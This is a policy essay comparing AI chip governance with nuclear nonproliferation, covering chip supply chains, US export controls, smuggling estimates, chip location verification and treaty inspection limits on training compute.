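Building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, much as training a frontier model requires a large number of chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024) mostly reject the nuclear comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, but they accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues take the comparison further. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and they liken this to the way the amount of fissile material affects the size of an explosion.

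Nonproliferation relies on a different fact about fissile material: a nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of it. Compute has no known minimum of this kind. More compute makes models better on average, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this average trend is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear.

Chips are also much less of an obstacle to anyone who obtains released or stolen model weights, since running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. By contrast, someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs plutonium to build one. Sastry and colleagues regard this difference as a significant limit to their own analogy.

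Buyers want more AI chips today than factories can make, but the world's stock is growing extremely fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about 36-fold in three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds slower growth in quarterly sales, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At either rate, a thousand missing chips become a smaller share of the total each year, and so easier to overlook.

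### From lithography machines to Nvidia

Chip factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips in the finest size classes, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, above all Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre processors at more than 90 per cent, using figures from the early 2020s.

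A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assumes that Nvidia will take 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. It expects Nvidia's chips that year to total 23 million H100-equivalents.

Chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear technology, and in that respect they are easier to control. Sastry and colleagues cite a count that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Persuading one Dutch company to refuse an order is much simpler than coordinating 59 manufacturers, provided the Dutch government agrees.

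### Finding and counting chips

Large AI sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated how much power its computers could use. They based the estimate on how much heat the buildings could get rid of, judging by the type, size and number of the cooling units. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other four groups could supply about 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and ghost images of moving fan blades suggested that some of them were already running.

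The images did not show which chips were inside. To estimate this, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. An inspector inside the building could count the chips far more accurately, because they are separate objects, more like sealed fuel assemblies than the plutonium in Rokkasho's tanks and pipes.

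Different chip models still need a common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual conversion to H100-equivalents, which divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. This leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much work the chip does in practice. For plutonium, by contrast, the IAEA can rely largely on mass in kilograms.

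It is much harder to tell who is using a chip than where it is. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies and use them over a network, so a data centre in one country can train a model for a customer in another. Plutonium can't be used remotely in this way, because a bomb has to physically contain it.

Chips are easier to smuggle than fissile material. They emit no radiation, so port equipment that might detect plutonium would miss them. Nuclear inspectors also use radiation to identify materials. Chip inspectors would have to rely more on serial numbers, seals and paperwork.

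### How compute security would work

Hendrycks and colleagues would first require anyone selling high-end chips to apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might be exempt, as long as they reported every resale and move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, much as they do for the IAEA. When an owner declared chips broken or obsolete, officials would verify their disposal to prevent secret resale.

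Unlike uranium, a chip can run software to check its own location. Computers at known places would exchange signals with it and time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. In practice, Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. They suggest that chips could also require a new cryptographic permit at regular intervals and shut down without one. A chip that connected only to others on an approved list would be of little use in a secret cluster.

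Manufacturers could add many of these features through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, without redesigning the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, alongside export controls, and don't expect it to provide perfect security. It would not affect chips from a manufacturer that left the features out. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would choose to guard its own chips, since it has no more interest than the United States in arming terrorists. They cite as a precedent the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

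### Shelf life and reuse

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen kilogram remains a danger for millennia. AI chips go out of date within years. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, and its B300 does about 2.5 times as much work in the same time. An ageing stockpile of chips therefore matters less each year if the danger comes from whoever has the most capable AI. But if any model above some fixed level of ability is dangerous, a working H100 is as useful for training one as it was when new, and becomes more useful if better training methods reduce the compute required.

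A bomb also uses up its plutonium, whereas a training run leaves the chips intact, so their owner can use them to train another model or run the first one. The comparison with fissile material is therefore slightly inaccurate, and Sastry and colleagues offer a better one in a footnote. They liken a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to uranium. People who monitor enrichment plants care less about the number of centrifuges than about breakout time, which is how long the plant would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

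### A significant quantity of compute

Suppose that governments agreed on a size of training run that nobody may carry out in secret. The number of chips it would take is:

N = F / (p × u × T)

The number of chips a training run needs is its total floating-point operations (FLOP) divided by the number of operations each chip performs during the run. That number is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, multiplied by its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves in practice) and the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), so a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 960 H100s.

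A threshold of 960 H100s running for a month is far less stable than its apparent counterpart, the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Given a year, a developer would need only 80 chips, whereas waiting longer does not reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb. A limit for AI would therefore have to apply to chips multiplied by time. The threshold also depends on how the developer trains. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train with them would need about 480 chips for the month.

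A cluster of this size would also be hard to find. Based on Sastry and colleagues' power figure for Nvidia's eight-chip servers, 960 H100s draw about 1.2 megawatts, less than half of 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is probably true of a site like Horinger, but 120 servers could be hidden in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors would then face the same problem of undeclared sites that nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq.

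A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by the standards of late 2026. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By the same formula, a run of that size would take about 96,000 H100s for a month. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times that of Horinger. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^24 operations in under 40 minutes. A developer that used a tenth of the site for a single 100-day run would reach about 4 × 10^26 operations, 400 times as many as in the worked example.

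F is the hardest term to fill in. The IAEA's 8 kilograms is based on the physics of the chain reaction, but no theory gives the number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous. Governments would have to choose a figure using tests and judgement, and Sastry and colleagues expect they would have to keep changing it as hardware and algorithms improve.

The formula is more useful when rearranged to give a breakout time, T = F / (N × p × u), for sites that inspectors already know about. Horinger would need about five weeks to perform 10^26 operations if Huawei's chips reached 40 per cent utilisation. The chips may well fall short of that, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's.

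### Whether the suppliers can keep their monopoly

In the AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something others can't get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such input. Smugglers get chips past export controls, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. They also think the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes.

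They exaggerate one part of the contrast by calling plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals", which suggests that they are naturally scarce. Both are made in industrial plants. The first countries to build such plants also had a temporary monopoly, but Pakistan, North Korea and others later built their own. The incentive has changed, however. Only a few governments ever wanted a bomb badly enough to copy those plants, while a Chinese company that learns to make good AI chips can sell as many as it produces.

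China is therefore the best test of the objection, and so far the monopoly has held up fairly well. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full Epoch AI report behind their summary puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

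Much of this output also depends on the foreign suppliers that China is trying to replace. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean manufacturers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total will use slower memory.

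The main bottleneck in the supply chain has moved from lithography to memory, however, and a government that monitored only ASML's machines would have missed the change. Because export controls keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times. This is slower and more expensive, and it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's process. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

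An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese-made HBM alone, where Nvidia's lead is nearly 200 to 1. But it is much too pessimistic about Huawei's total production, where the lead is about 25 to 1. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Horowitz and Kahn, who gave no date for the end of the monopoly, may be right that it is temporary, but on these numbers it could last into the 2030s.

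For anyone who believes that a single builder is enough to endanger the world, though, the relevant measure is Huawei's total output rather than its market share. Its 2026 output would, on paper, equip about 900 clusters of the size in the worked example. Similarly, a country with 4 per cent as much plutonium as the United States would still be a nuclear power. Chip controls can plausibly keep China behind the frontier, which is what a government mainly worried about its rivals wants. But they cannot keep China below a fixed limit anywhere near 10^24 FLOP, which would require China's consent.

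A further problem is that models are easier to run on Chinese hardware than to train on it. On 1 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip already handles large-scale traffic from real users and produces about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a single request, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). DeepSeek hopes the release will help other teams move to domestic chips (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). By contrast, when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia.

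That may not remain true for long. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Other countries cannot yet turn to Huawei in the same way. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers already want more than it can make. Once Huawei has chips to spare, the United States and its allies will face a more lenient competitor, as nuclear exporters did before they formed their suppliers' group.

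## Chip export controls and how well they have held

As long as Nvidia dominates the market, the US government can decide who may buy most of the world's best AI chips. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022, through rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

### What needs a licence

BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips to certain countries and buyers. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a manufacturer couldn't lower the score by quoting that speed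 instead.

American export controls can cover chips made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it uses American software and equipment, and under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims authority over advanced chips that anyone makes with them. The rule lets one government control a supply chain that runs through several countries.

The controls also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it added Huawei in 2019. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips will be used elsewhere. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that BIS had to restate this rule in May 2026. After a sale, officials can carry out an end-use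 check, visiting the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be.

### Four years of changes

The first rules, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the data-rate limit, in a package meant to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

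In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that capped chip imports even for friendly countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculated that each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

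In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to allow sales again. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By then the Chinese government had begun restricting H20 imports itself.

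The biggest loosening came in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began judging each application on its merits. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. The licence conditions in the Federal Register include independent laboratory testing of every shipment, checks on who uses the chips remotely, and a cap on sales to China at half the number that American customers receive.

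### Renting instead of buying

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could usually rent them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this the "path of least resistance" around the controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the bill became law.

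The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

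"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By Rhodium's conversion, that is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take 38 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to train a small model without anyone needing a licence, but far too few to train a frontier model.

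The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one system, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers. That would be little use for training one large model, but it could be enough to run many copies of a finished one.

The duty continues after export, so if a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security, but the exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can also train language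 models.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in the four Asian countries (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026).

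### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number most likely comes from Epoch AI's report, which estimates 466,000. Many of those chips were newer than the H100, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

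Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first collected public allegations of diversion from court cases and the press, covering about 157,000 chips. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for unnoticed smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

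The second method started from the market inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal, so journalists can talk to the sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

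The agreement between the two is less reassuring because some of the same chips may appear in both. The assumed detection rate also draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling. With the same evidence, the true total is eight times as large if 10 per cent of smuggling comes to light rather than 80 per cent. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with an even wider range.

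Trade statistics give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The nonprofit C4ADS used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes, including purchases by universities, as Kondi (2026) describes in *Covert Compute*. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough for about 300 clusters of 960 H100s, each of which could train a model with 10^24 operations in a month.

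### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Two cases account for most of the alleged smuggling. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The remaining 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, are the equivalent of what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for". Measurement error cannot explain a gap that large in a count of chips.

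Chips that have not been installed have not necessarily been smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. He said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he had shared no sensitive information with her.

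Huang did concede that smuggling happens, telling the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had done so. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggler might be a customer's customer's customer. The CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, interviewed by Tavenner, supports this account of the trade. He says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it could be diverted at each sale.

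Smugglers have also fooled inspectors. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to a House committee, cited a press investigation into servers that had already gone to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the servers' serial numbers onto other machines. Nuclear inspectors look for the same trick when they check for dummy fuel assemblies.

### Locating a chip by its reply

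Serial numbers are easier to fake than the signal timing that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for locating chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, which proves that no other computer is answering. If the round trip takes time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip cannot be more than:

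d ≤ c × t / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out China, since even the island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, including Beijing, or it could be in Singapore on a slow connection. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply only justifies a closer look. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a reply from there would have to be extremely fast to rule China out.

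*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between proving exactly where a chip is and proving that it is not in a forbidden country. Signal delay is suited only to the second task, but that is usually all export controls require.

In a 2026 report, CSET researchers compared five ways to locate chips: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal timing passed their tests of whether a method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET recommends combining the two, with a small number of physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

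CSET treats location checks as a source of leads and a way to make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken or still in its box. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal which customer is using it, and concludes that tracking isn't feasible at scale. CSET's simulations answer the complaint about cost well, but not the one about customers, which is why the new rule on rented chips matters.

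Nvidia has already begun to use the method. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and relies partly on signal delay. Even if all 100,000 were the powerful B300, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. The arrangement also leaves Nvidia to check its own customers.

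The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what the chip was computing. That would protect privacy, but it would also prevent the software from detecting a forbidden training run. The bill was still before Congress when Huang testified. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

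### One government in place of a cartel

The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists because any of its 48 governments could undercut the others. The United States has had less need of such a group for chips because almost every advanced chip depends on American designs or tools. It can act nearly alone and therefore faster, and it has changed its policy at least eight times since the first rules. Thresholds for hardware that becomes outdated within a few years need frequent revision, and a group that works by consensus would struggle to keep up.

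A government that sets export controls on its own can bargain them away. When the United States let Nvidia sell H20 chips in return for a share of the revenue, it let commercial interests weaken a security control, which is roughly what the nuclear suppliers had organised to prevent.

Chip controls also differ from nuclear controls in purpose. Nuclear export controls support a treaty under which a country that gives up the bomb and accepts inspection can expect access to peaceful nuclear technology. The chip controls are not part of any such bargain. Some of their aims would appeal to any country, and the November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and attacks on computer networks. Yet the accompanying press notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the government to promoting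 American technology around the world. The H200 conditions include a promise that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. That promise helps the United States stay ahead but has little to do with whether anyone builds a dangerous system. Export controls also do not limit what American companies train at home.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a worldwide system, but the United States imposed it on other countries without their agreement, and protests from allies and industry helped end it. The November rule formally repeals most of it. Instead, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on what they can buy.

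### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the controls give China a reason to make its own chips, which is truer of some controls than of others. A ban on selling chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many of those orders Huawei can fill. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers gained market share again in 2025, particularly in machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it. Lithography remains one of their weakest areas. It is likely that the controls have encouraged China to replace foreign technology but that the main obstacles to doing so remain.

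The export controls clearly still limit Chinese computing power. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which nobody would pay if Huawei could supply an equally good machine. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies costly manufacturing and unreliable software as China's main obstacles, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Chip controls do little to prevent this.

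The decision to let China buy H200s was a rough test of what happens when the United States relaxes its export controls. If the controls were the main reason for China's effort to replace Nvidia, relaxing them should have weakened that effort. But *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in late November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Since the Chinese government left so many idle, it seems determined to build up its own industry whatever the United States allows, although four years of export controls may have made it so determined.

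## Inspecting data centres and AI companies

Export controls influence who gets AI chips, but they don't limit what the owners train with them. A treaty that limited training would need inspectors to establish how many chips exist, where they are, what they are computing, and whether anyone has hidden some. IAEA inspectors ask similar questions about uranium and plutonium. For AI, the difficulty depends on which limits the inspectors have to enforce. The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 proposes some of the most detailed limits.

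### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the agreement's technical body can order a pause. Developers don't need permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

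A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that exist when the agreement starts. Developers trained many of these models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights. Nobody can take the weights back, but governments can still try to stop people from improving the models much. People may keep using existing models, and the technical body can make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

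These limits would have little effect if anyone could secretly own thousands of chips. The draft therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Members have 120 days to register their clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and must update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners keep their chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is. A small cluster may have to move into a larger site, where its owner would use it remotely, as cloud customers do now.

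Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses. They chose 10^24 because they think models of that size are not dangerous if trained with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. The number was already below the frontier, since training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24. They cite as a precedent the 1974 American-Soviet treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit that was also not derived from physics.

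### What sixteen chips can do

At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a run requires approval, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where runs are banned. So someone could finish a run that requires approval on two ordinary eight-chip servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without having to declare any hardware.

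Scher and colleagues accept this. They consider training on that scale harmless for now, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Their own calculation, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, gives two years and 7.3 days. Two years is probably the better estimate for a skilled violator, and a government might well be willing to wait that long.

The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about six months at 40 per cent utilisation, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Somebody could download a powerful open-weight model and train it past the limit on hardware the draft lets them keep at home. That looks like a much better use of 16 chips than training a model from scratch.

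A violator might also link several small groups of chips. The draft counts them as one cluster if they work on a task together, or if the connections between machines are faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than an ordinary internet connection provides. Ten groups of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months if they worked together without losing speed. That would plainly break the rules, but inspectors would have to notice that ten ordinary-looking pairs of servers were working together.

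### Counting the chips

Nuclear inspectors begin with the operator's ledger, and an inspectorate could create a similar ledger for new chips at the factory. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and testing to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. As a precedent, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

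Older chips are harder to track because nobody has kept a complete record of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. Governments could probably do better, because they can demand sales records that researchers never see.

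To enforce MIRI's limit by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to be far more accurate than nuclear material accounting is. Eighty H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a year, and they make up about four in every million of the world's stock. At a reprocessing plant the size of Rokkasho, one significant quantity is one part in a thousand of a year's plutonium, and conventional accounting cannot reliably detect a loss of that size. With chips, the errors come from lost paperwork, theft and smuggling rather than from measurement. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is nearly 6,000 times those 80.

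### Confirming where they are

Once a country has declared its sites, inspectors can visit them and compare the chips with the register. Between visits, they can monitor the chips with seals, cameras and perhaps signal timing. Governments have disclosed more sensitive locations than these. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

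*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends enforcing export controls with remote video inspections and short-notice requests for a buyer to send back a particular chip, partly to test methods that a treaty might later need.

### Checking what the chips are computing

An inspector who has found and counted the chips still has to determine whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. The simplest method is to require slow connections between the chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so a data centre with slow connections could still answer users' questions but would be of little use for training.

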